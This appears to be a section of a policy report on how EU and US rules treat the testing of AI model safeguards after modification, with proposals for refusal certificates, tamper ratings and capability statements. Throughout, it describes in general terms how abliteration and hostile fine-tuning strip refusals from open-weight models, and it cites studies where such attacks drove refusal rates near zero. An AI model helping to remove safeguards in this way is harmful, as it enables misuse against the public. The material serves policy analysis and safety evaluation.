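European and American rules require or encourage some developers to test their safeguards, but none of the rules in the table sets a minimum for how much a model must still refuse after it is modified. The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring developers to test refusal after modification, because it names fine-tuning attacks.

| Rule | Legal force | Who it covers | Tests after modification | Pass mark for safety |
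|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Law, with fines since August 2026 | Providers of the most capable models | Adversarial testing, in general terms | None |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary | Companies that sign it | Names fine-tuning attacks | Each company sets its own |
| European Commission guidelines on modifiers | Not binding, but they guide enforcement | People who modify someone else's model | Only above a computing threshold | None |
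| NIST AI 800-1, draft | Voluntary | Mainly original developers | Suggests attacks with access to the weights | Developer chooses the metric |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Frontier AI companies | Each company designs its own | Each company sets its own |
| White House accord | Voluntary, no penalties | Six companies | Outside auditor to monitor safety | Control standards due in January 2027 |

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

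The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places some duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, but the Act exempts most free, open-source models. A provider can meet all these duties without measuring refusals.

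Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Open-source models are not exempt. Providers must evaluate their models, try to make them misbehave (adversarial testing), and reduce the risks they find. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. Models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

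The threshold leaves out many of the models that people modify. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 32 billion parameters, the top of the range in Young's study, would reach it only after about 52 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (52 \times 10^{12}) \approx 10^{25}$$

The Commission can designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. Otherwise, the developer of a typical mid-sized open-weight model has no duty under these rules to attack the model's safeguards.

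### Fine-tuning attacks in the code of practice

A provider can show that it meets the duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate. Independent experts led the drafting of the code. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, publishes the full text of the part on systemic risk online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who chaired the drafting of that part assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

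Measure 5.1 of the code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". What counts as sufficient depends partly on how the company releases the model, so a model with open weights should need more robust safeguards than a chatbot that nobody outside the company can retrain. The examples in the measure are open-ended, so it could cover abliteration without naming it. The code also lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", which describes abliteration well, as a possible source of systemic risk.

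An appendix to the code requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods to test safeguards under the same kinds of attack. It does not specify a refusal rate, modification budget or list of attacks. Each company defines its own levels of risk, mainly by what the model can do, and decides which levels are acceptable. The company must leave a safety margin that allows for people getting around its safeguards or switching them off.

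The more a company's case for release relies on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them. A developer that argues its open-weight model knows too little biology to be dangerous, even without refusals, needs little evidence that the refusals would survive fine-tuning. If a developer instead relies on refusals to make a more capable model acceptable, it has to show that they withstand fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that this would be difficult, since all 21 models they attacked ended up with high harmfulness scores. If the developer can't show that the risk is acceptable, the code forbids it to release the model. A signatory that wants to publish weights therefore has good reason to argue that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned its own open model for harmful use before release.

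The code is more specific about a company's own modifications. If further training materially undermines the case for a model's safety, the company must repeat the full risk assessment before it releases the new version. But a company can skip some steps, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on capability tests, and the company must not know of any difference in safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. A company that never measured refusals after fine-tuning might not know of any difference. But it would have trouble arguing that weaker refusals were unforeseeable, because several studies have found that even harmless fine-tuning can cause them.

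Signatories send their results to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, in a report on each model. The report must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks with capabilities drawn out as fully as possible, which is much like measuring the safety gap. It must also include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five examples are too few to check a grader, because one that mislabels 10% of responses still has a 59% chance of labeling all five correctly. The AI Office can ask for more, but customers may see only a summary, which the code requires companies to publish only where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

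The code concentrates on four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, but only those that arise from the most advanced capabilities and significantly affect the EU market. The code would probably not cover the credit assistant in Seth and colleagues' case study, which stopped refusing requests for unlawful lending decisions.

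The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists model recalls among the actions the Commission has been able to take since August 2026, but recalling an open-weight model could only stop further downloads.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too, with duties of their own. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) limits this to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, it compares the computing used for the modification, $C_{\text{mod}}$, with the computing used to train the original, $C_{\text{orig}}$:

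$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{orig}}$$

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

Very few modifications come close to these thresholds. The computing needed for ordinary training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so someone who fine-tunes the whole model would need about a third as much text as the developer used to reach a third of the original computing. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 5 trillion. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a model with 6.9 billion parameters used 305 million tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 1/2,600 of the lower fixed threshold.

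Abliteration uses even less compute. It estimates a refusal signal and edits the weights with almost no training, so it's unclear how much of the work would count toward the thresholds. Young's most elaborate kind of search took a median of 81 minutes on one processor. If the processor performed 10¹⁵ operations per second throughout, the total would be about 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. Even if all of them counted, the lower fixed threshold would be nearly 7,000 times that total, and the higher one nearly 700,000 times.

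Under the computing criterion, a person who removes nearly all of a model's refusals doesn't become its provider. That conclusion is open to argument, because the underlying test is whether the change is significant, and computing is only an indicator of that. One of Young's edits cut Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate from 89.3% to 0.6%, and a regulator could call the equivalent edit to a more capable model a significant change in that model's systemic risk.

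However, the guidelines also say that a company can't escape the systemic-risk duties by arguing that its safeguards make a model harmless. The Commission holds that the risk comes from the model's capabilities and remains even when safeguards reduce the danger. By that reasoning, removing a model's refusals arguably doesn't create systemic risk. Still, a change can be significant without moving a model into or out of the systemic-risk group, and the code treats the removal of guardrails as a source of risk.

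The European Commission's FAQ treats the one-third figure as the condition for becoming a provider, while the guidelines it explains treat it only as an indicator. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall outside the rules. The FAQ also states that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until a court rules otherwise, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so people who abliterate models are unlikely to face a provider's duties. Hobbyists may have a further defence, because the Act counts a model as put on the market only if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity, even if it is free.

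The Commission's reasoning for the threshold suggests that the original developer of a model with systemic risk should consider abliteration before release, rather than leaving it to the modifier. The Commission argues that the modifier should assess a very large modification because the developer can't reasonably foresee how it will change the model's systemic risk. But any developer can foresee abliteration, since thousands of abliterated models are online. For a smaller open-weight model, these provisions don't require either the developer or the modifier to measure the refusals that remain.

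A modifier who crossed the threshold would usually only have to document the changes and the new training data, and apply a copyright policy to that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier would also have to notify the European Commission and take on the full duties of evaluation and risk reduction. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the threshold today, but expects the number to grow as people use more computing for fine-tuning. It may change its approach as the technology develops. Abliteration would still fall below the threshold, because it is designed to need little computing.

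The guidelines also treat a model as legally the same after its provider retrains or compresses it, even though every weight may have changed, whereas a tester who identifies models by hash would count the result as a different model. The legal definition makes sense for continuing duties such as risk assessment, but it means a certificate for one set of weights could lapse while the model's legal identity stays the same.

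### European standards

A business that builds a product on someone else's model may have duties as the provider of an AI system, a separate category in the Act. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as many used in hiring or lending. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for these rules at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A regulator must then presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers, unless the regulator can prove otherwise.

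The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards lists robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment among the topics of standards now being developed. A robustness standard might eventually lead to tests of a finished lending assistant, including the effects of its fine-tuning. But the current work covers only high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, so it doesn't address whether an original model's refusals survive later changes. The law would allow a standard on that question, because under the European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the Commission can also request standards on the duties of general-purpose model providers, including those for systemic risk.

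Even the standards for high-risk systems are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies developing most of them, decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, hoping to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the delay allows time for the necessary standards to become available.

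ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, helps organisations set up a management system for their AI work. It covers an organisation's procedures rather than the measured behaviour of a particular model, such as its refusal rate. The European Commission also found that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard.

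### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published draft guidance that covers the problem in more practical detail than the EU's code. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) is a second public draft from January 2025. It is voluntary and mainly addresses the original developers of models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to public safety.

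Like the Commission, the institute can include a model that refuses dangerous requests. Its guidance covers any model that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks well, even if the developer supplies it with safeguards.

The draft recommends testing those safeguards by red-teaming, in which a group plays the part of an attacker. The developer should consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to direct access to the weights, and find the lowest level at which the team succeeds. For an open-weight model, this clearly includes testing fine-tuning and abliteration. The team should have at least as much information about the model as an attacker would. If the team has less time, skill or money than an attacker, the developer should make the task easier. This guards against the kind of weak testing that Qi and colleagues exposed.

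The draft has developers choose a performance metric for the red team, but it doesn't specify one or set a required result. The institute acknowledges that safeguards are often brittle and that few techniques exist to judge whether they are adequate in real conditions. It therefore suggests that developers leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimate and the risk they anticipate in the real world, partly because attackers keep learning after release. It calls the danger that remains with safeguards in place "residual risk", which depends on much more than a refusal rate.

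The draft's suggested protections include training that makes safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning. The draft also advises developers of open-weight models to work with hosting platforms against versions that people distribute to increase misuse. A platform could identify such versions by a measured refusal rate instead of tags such as "uncensored", though the draft doesn't propose this.

### State laws and the White House accord

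California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is binding. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies that build the most advanced models to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

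Under this approach, a developer largely decides for itself whether to test a model after hostile fine-tuning. If it claims that its safeguards resist tampering, officials may be able to ask for the evidence. The usefulness of that evidence depends partly on how much detail companies have to give about their methods. Singer and colleagues count this among the choices California makes as it puts the law into practice. Officials could repeat the work if they had a list of attacks, budgets and worst results, but they would learn little from a statement that the developer "tested robustness".

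The federal government has sought voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. It contained no dates at first (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). In early December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies and set a deadline for hiring outside auditors (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Each company must have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December, but there is no penalty for missing the date.

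An auditor could attack a company's open-weight models and report how much of their refusal behavior remains. But the December deadline is only for hiring the auditor and doesn't cover what the auditor must measure. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews, so the companies may have to settle more details then.

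The auditors' qualifications are another concern. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a large loophole in the accord's independent assessments and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a stricter rule, but the concern is reasonable because two auditors who use different attacks can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

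In August 2026, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It had not released the text as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether the framework covered modified versions or set any threshold.

### What companies do without a requirement

In a 2025 indicator, the Future of Life Institute compared how eight AI companies protect their model weights and what they do to keep safeguards in place when others fine-tune their models. Seven had released the weights of at least one model: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. It recorded "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for the open-weight releases of all seven.

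Anthropic was the only one of the eight companies in the comparison with no open-weight release. It let customers fine-tune an older, smaller model through Amazon's cloud service, with safety measures in place. Google had similar measures on its own fine-tuning service.

The indicator is based on what companies published, not on attacks against their models, so it can't show how much of each model's refusal behavior would survive an attack. Its yes-or-no entries also hide some differences between companies. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the training data of its open models and tested them after hostile fine-tuning, but it got the same entry as the other six companies. That is fair for refusals, because neither step protects them. Whether it is fair for biological knowledge depends on how much filtering helps a model resist such fine-tuning, which researchers still dispute.

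## What could a workable standard certify, and who could require it?

None of these rules specifies how a laboratory should rate a model's resistance to tampering. Safes, encryption hardware and bank cards have had such ratings for decades. The methods used to describe attacks on those products work fairly well for AI models, but a good rating for a model would mostly not imply the same protection.

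### How other fields rate tampering

ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), usually known as UL 687, sorts safes into classes such as TL-15 and TRTL-30, named for the tools used in the test and the minutes the safe must withstand them. A TL-15 safe must withstand two technicians with hand tools, drills and pressure devices for 15 minutes. A TL-30 safe must last 30 minutes, and the technicians may also use power saws and cutting wheels. For TRTL-30, they may use a cutting torch as well. Only time with a tool on the safe counts, so a full test can take hours.

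The owner of a rated safe learns roughly how long an alarm company has to get there, but no rating guarantees that the safe is unbreakable. Nobody is coming to stop a person who has downloaded a model and is working on it at home, so a time rating for a model would measure only how much effort an attack takes.

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), known as FIPS 140-3, defines four security levels for encryption products. The chipmaker AMD's *Physical Security* describes what each level requires of hardware. Level 1 requires only production-grade components. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show evidence of tampering. At level 3, a strong enclosure must detect someone opening it and immediately erase the unprotected secrets inside, and level 4 extends that detection to the whole enclosure. A file hash is roughly equivalent to a level 2 seal, since it reveals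 a change to a model without preventing it. Levels 3 and 4 have no counterpart for open-weight models, because an open-weight model is an ordinary file on the attacker's machine and can't erase itself.

The Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of computer products, has the most detailed method, which adds up points for the effort an attack takes. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, adapts the method to chip cards and scores each attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it on another card. The evaluator assumes that whoever finds the attack writes step-by-step instructions and passes them to someone else. If the first attacker extracts a master key that every card shares, repeating the attack earns no points, because the instructions already contain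 the key.

Someone who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result has done much the same thing. The table applies the card scale to open-weight models by analogy. The last two columns are estimates, not ENISA's figures.

| Factor | Points on the card scale | Routine abliteration | Hardest attack on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find the attack | 0–6 | 1 | 6 |
| Expertise | 0–7 | 2 | 7 |
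| Inside knowledge of the product | 0–9 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of samples needed | 0–3 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0–7 | 1 | 7 |
| Special test samples | 0–9 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating the attack, all factors | 0–35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 20 |

A card needs 16 points for the lowest of the four grades and 31 for the highest. Routine abliteration scores 4. Even an attack that took several kinds of expert more than four months with custom-built equipment would score only 20, still in the lowest grade, because the weights are public, one download is enough and everyone else can copy the result. (An attack that is not practical at all counts as the highest grade, but no published defence has reached that standard.)

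The scale was designed for cards, and O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, slides from an industry body for secure chips, complains that people apply it to products it was never meant for. Many connected devices each hold a unique key, so an attacker who extracts one key has broken only one device. An attack is much more serious when it scales. Opening a hundred TL-30 safes takes at least 50 hours of work with tools, whereas a model stripped of its safeguards can be copied a hundred times after one successful edit.

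An AI standard can still borrow from these fields by naming the tools allowed, stating the time and level of skill, and defining exactly what counts as a break. UL's test for home security containers, for example, specifies the size of the hole that counts as entry. *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, the drug-storage rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets a separate time for each kind of attack on a safe, with 10 man-minutes against forced entry and 20 man-hours against manipulation of the lock. Results for fine-tuning and abliteration should likewise be reported separately, since a model can resist one and not the other.

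### Three possible certificates

A laboratory could issue three quite different documents. The expiry periods in the table are suggestions.

| | Refusal certificate | Tamper rating | Capability statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | This file refuses a stated share of harmful requests | The original model's refusals survive listed modifications at a stated budget | With its refusals gone, the model stays below a stated level of dangerous capability |
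| Who applies | Modifier, or the host that runs the model | Original developer | Original developer |
| Expires | After a year, or when the laboratory retires the prompts | After six months, or when the list of attacks changes | After a year, or when much better training methods or tools appear |
| Void if | The weights or system prompt change | Anyone breaks the safeguard within the budget | Anyone exceeds the stated level within the budget |

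### A refusal certificate for one file

A certificate for one specific fine-tuned model is the easiest to issue. The company submits the finished weights, and the laboratory computes the file's hash and runs the test. The report needs to include the hash, the original model, the system prompt, the languages and kinds of request covered, the version of the prompt set, and the grader's measured accuracy. It would also give the refusal rate with its margin of error, and measures of over-refusal, ability and harmfulness.

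The pass mark has to be higher than the required refusal rate to allow for chance. If a standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a class of requests, and a laboratory tests it on 1,000 prompts drawn at random from that class, the model would need to refuse about 962 of them to show with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. That is before any correction for the grader's errors.

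A buyer who receives the weights can recompute their hash and compare it with the one on the certificate. This isn't possible when the buyer only sends requests to a supplier's server, so the assessment has to include the supplier. The supplier would declare which weights file it runs, and the laboratory would send unannounced test prompts through an ordinary customer account to check that the service still behaves like the certified model.

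Compressed copies have different hashes and would need their own tests. So would a model combined with a new adapter, even if the original file is unchanged. A supplier that updates its model every month would pay for twelve tests a year unless the standard allowed a shorter retest for small changes. A shorter test is reasonable for compression, because the laboratory can run the same prompts through both versions and look for differences. It is harder to justify after fine-tuning, since Cao and colleagues found that even a different random seed could change compliance by up to 26 percentage points.

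### A tamper rating for the original model

Here the original developer submits a model before release, and the laboratory attacks it. A European standard for testing computer products, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), suggests how to keep such tests comparable. It defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work each task requires, so that a laboratory can plan an evaluation of fixed length. A tamper rating could specify, say, two engineers with fine-tuning experience, ten working days, a fixed amount of computing and a published list of attack types. ENISA treats its list of attacks as a minimum and encourages laboratories to look for others, and a tamper rating should do the same.

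The report would give the worst result for each type of attack, the number of attempts (including failures), the utility limit, and the hashes of the modified models. The laboratory would keep those models so that others could check the results.

Such a rating would currently show poor resistance to hostile modification. If the pass mark had been 50% residual refusal, all ten models that Young abliterated would have failed. A developer might still want the rating published if its model cost ten times as much to break as a rival's, but the extra cost would protect the public only until someone uploaded a copy with the safeguards removed.

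The rating makes more sense for benign fine-tuning. Each company customises its own copy and wants to keep the refusals. Copying, which ruins the comparison with safes, matters much less here because an accidental loss of refusals in one company's copy doesn't weaken another's. A laboratory could fine-tune the original model on a varied sample of business datasets and report how often refusal retention stayed above 90%. Customers could then choose a base model that usually keeps its refusals after ordinary customisation, and still have their own version tested afterwards. A run of failures among customers who had followed the stated conditions would void this rating, but an attacker's success would not.

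### A statement of what the model can do without refusals

The developer could also assume that modification will remove the model's refusals, and report what remains. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, using the company's own training systems. In one round of training, they rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, and its general ability held up. In further rounds, they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

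For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors for it to find. They then tested it on four sets of questions. The released model had scored zero on one set, about the stages of creating a biological threat, because it refused to answer. The retrained model exceeded the expert baseline of 20% on that set, but it was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below its threshold for high risk, on one set and lower on the other three. In four further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

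Retraining the model with 264 practice challenges hardly improved its hacking. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no version solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model never refused in these tests, so a refusal rate would not have measured how much danger its safeguards were preventing.

This design avoids the main weakness of a tamper rating, because a new way of removing refusals can't overturn a result that already assumes they are gone. The result depends on how well the testers drew out the model's abilities. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their tools fairly basic, so a real attacker might draw out more.

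Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the other open models they compared with gpt-oss, so this comparison errs in the opposite direction, making gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it probably was. That supports their conclusion that the release added little risk to what was already available. But a standard based only on added risk would allow total risk to rise gradually. If each of five successive models scored 4 points more than the last, every developer could truthfully report a small increase while the highest available score rose by 20. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

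An absolute limit requires a published threshold, and OpenAI didn't publish one. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and asked for clear criteria for high capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the decision relied on a changing reference point and internal frameworks, without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

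METR's review was useful but much narrower than a certification. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved the text before publication. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether the company should release the weights. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR considered five of its six urgent requests met and the sixth, on the criteria, only partly met.

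A certificate would therefore have to state the threshold set in advance, the attacker's assumed budget and skill, the tests and their expert baselines, the refusal rate after retraining, and the best score from any method the testers tried. The tests would also have to be run on the released file. OpenAI ran these experiments on a near-final version of gpt-oss with similar capabilities, which is fine for a research paper, but a certificate with that version's hash wouldn't match the file people download.

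### Who could require a certificate

A regulator can write a rating into law. Under the US drug-storage rule, businesses that keep small quantities of the most tightly controlled drugs in a safe must use one that meets the stated times or their equivalent. A regulator could do the same for AI models, and in the EU a harmonised standard would give companies a simple way to show that they comply. But Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification in several countries, which makes it hard to determine who is accountable for harm. A law could require a capability statement from the original developer and a refusal certificate from the company that sells the finished product. Such a law would be hard to enforce against an anonymous uploader in between.

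Public buyers can require a standard for their own purchases without regulating anyone else. FIPS 140-3 is compulsory for US federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information, and for contractors who run such systems on their behalf. It is optional for private companies. Accredited laboratories test each product, a joint US and Canadian programme checks the reports, and agencies in both countries accept the result. The programme eventually moves old validations to a historical list, which agencies should not use for purchasing decisions.

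An agency could ask for a refusal certificate in the same way when it buys a customised assistant. This is probably the most practical place to start, because the agency knows which product it is buying, the supplier wants the contract, and either of them can check the hash. If the requirement is badly designed, the agency can change it in the next contract without waiting for a new law.

Hosting platforms handle far more models than any government buyer does. A platform such as Hugging Face could compute the hash of each upload and display a certificate only beside the exact file it covers. It could also test uploads itself, but at the recent rate of about 338 original uncensored models a month, having two people grade 1,000 responses from each would take over 11,000 hours a month, or about 70 full-time staff. A platform would have to rely on automatic graders and reserve human checks for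 disputed results. Uploaders who disliked the label could move their files elsewhere.

Insurers have long experience with ratings of this kind. In 1894, a board of fire insurers set up the organisation that became UL, and *Guide to Physical Security* (1980), an American manual, explains how safes are classified and how insurance affects the choice of a safe. An insurer could offer a lower premium to a business whose chatbot has a refusal certificate, and reject a claim if the business had changed the weights. To set the discount, though, the insurer would need to know how much less it pays in claims when a chatbot refuses 97% of harmful requests rather than 90%. Until insurers have that claims data, they can use certificates to ask better questions but not to calculate premiums.

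### Objections and replies

The most obvious danger is that a customer will see a certificate and conclude that the product is safe in every respect. NIST's FIPS 140-3 warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and makes the operator responsible for deciding whether the protection is adequate and for accepting the remaining risk. A warning in the document won't reach a customer who sees only a logo, so a refusal certificate should state its scope next to the result, such as "refused 97% of single English requests in eight categories, July 2027". A tamper rating for benign fine-tuning needs even more care, because buyers could easily mistake it for a rating of resistance to attackers.

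Suppliers may also train their models to pass the test. For a refusal certificate, keeping the prompts secret and replacing them regularly would reduce this problem. For a tamper rating, a developer can prepare for the listed attacks, as the inventors of several defences have done, so evaluators need time to try attacks of their own choosing. In O'Donoghue's group, the shared attack catalogue is only guidance, and each evaluator must work independently of it. Different evaluators will produce somewhat different results this way, but a completely predictable test would be worse.

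People who remove refusals could use the scores too. A public ranking of tamper resistance would point them to the weakest models, and an official test would help them check their work. They already have public prompt sets and graders, so a refusal certificate would give them little extra help if its prompts stay secret. Detailed reports on successful attacks are a more serious concern. The smart-card field publishes general outlines and leaves the details to the certification bodies, and members of O'Donoghue's group sign non-disclosure agreements. Wallace and colleagues similarly described their training only in general terms and did not release the retrained models. A tamper rating could likewise make the result public and give the full method to accredited laboratories. But this would make it harder for outside researchers, who exposed the flaws in earlier tests of TAR and RepNoise, to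 find flaws in later tests.

Testing could burden small developers. ENISA estimates that attacking a new chip from scratch takes about three person-months, and a capability statement modelled on the gpt-oss study assumes an attacker with a seven-figure budget, which few university groups could afford. A refusal certificate is much cheaper. At $50 an hour, the 33 hours of human grading estimated earlier would cost about $1,650, plus computing and the laboratory's fees. The expensive tests can also be limited to the models that justify them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, limits its proposals to open-weight models at or near the frontier in risky domains, to avoid burdening the rest.

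Certification could also harm open models as a whole. If a government required every model to pass a hostile tamper test, current open-weight models would fail and the rule would amount to a ban. Tse and colleagues list the benefits of open weights: outsiders can audit a model and check its developer's claims, hospitals and others can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and communities can adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the additional risk. This is a strong reason not to make the tamper test compulsory, but it doesn't apply to the other certificates. A fine-tuned open model can earn a refusal certificate as readily as a closed one, and in one respect more easily, because the laboratory and the buyer can both inspect the file.

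A capability statement would restrict openness more, since a model above the threshold couldn't obtain one. Tse and colleagues accept that the margin of safety for open weights has to differ from that for closed models, because the developer loses most of its controls at release, and they note that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specific to open weights. Özcan and colleagues argue that common standards would also protect openness, because a single serious misuse could turn the public against it. A standard that no model ever failed would provide little protection, but it is unclear whether developers would accept a threshold that blocked one of their own releases.

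Finally, some lawful users need fewer refusals. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask. Refusal rates among 31 public models reached 98.2%, and even the model that answered the most questions answered only two-thirds of them. The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, and the researchers work for a company that develops military models, so these rates overstate how often an ordinary soldier would meet a refusal, but the need is still real. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that closed military models should not refuse at all.

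A general refusal certificate wouldn't suit such a model, and its absence shouldn't count against the buyer or the supplier. FIPS 140-3 already makes a comparable exception by letting agencies use encryption products approved for classified work in place of validated ones. A standard could also define separate profiles for security research, medicine or defence, each listing the requests a model must answer and those it must refuse. A defence profile would have to specify who may hold the weights, because anyone who obtained a copy could get the answers intended for military users.
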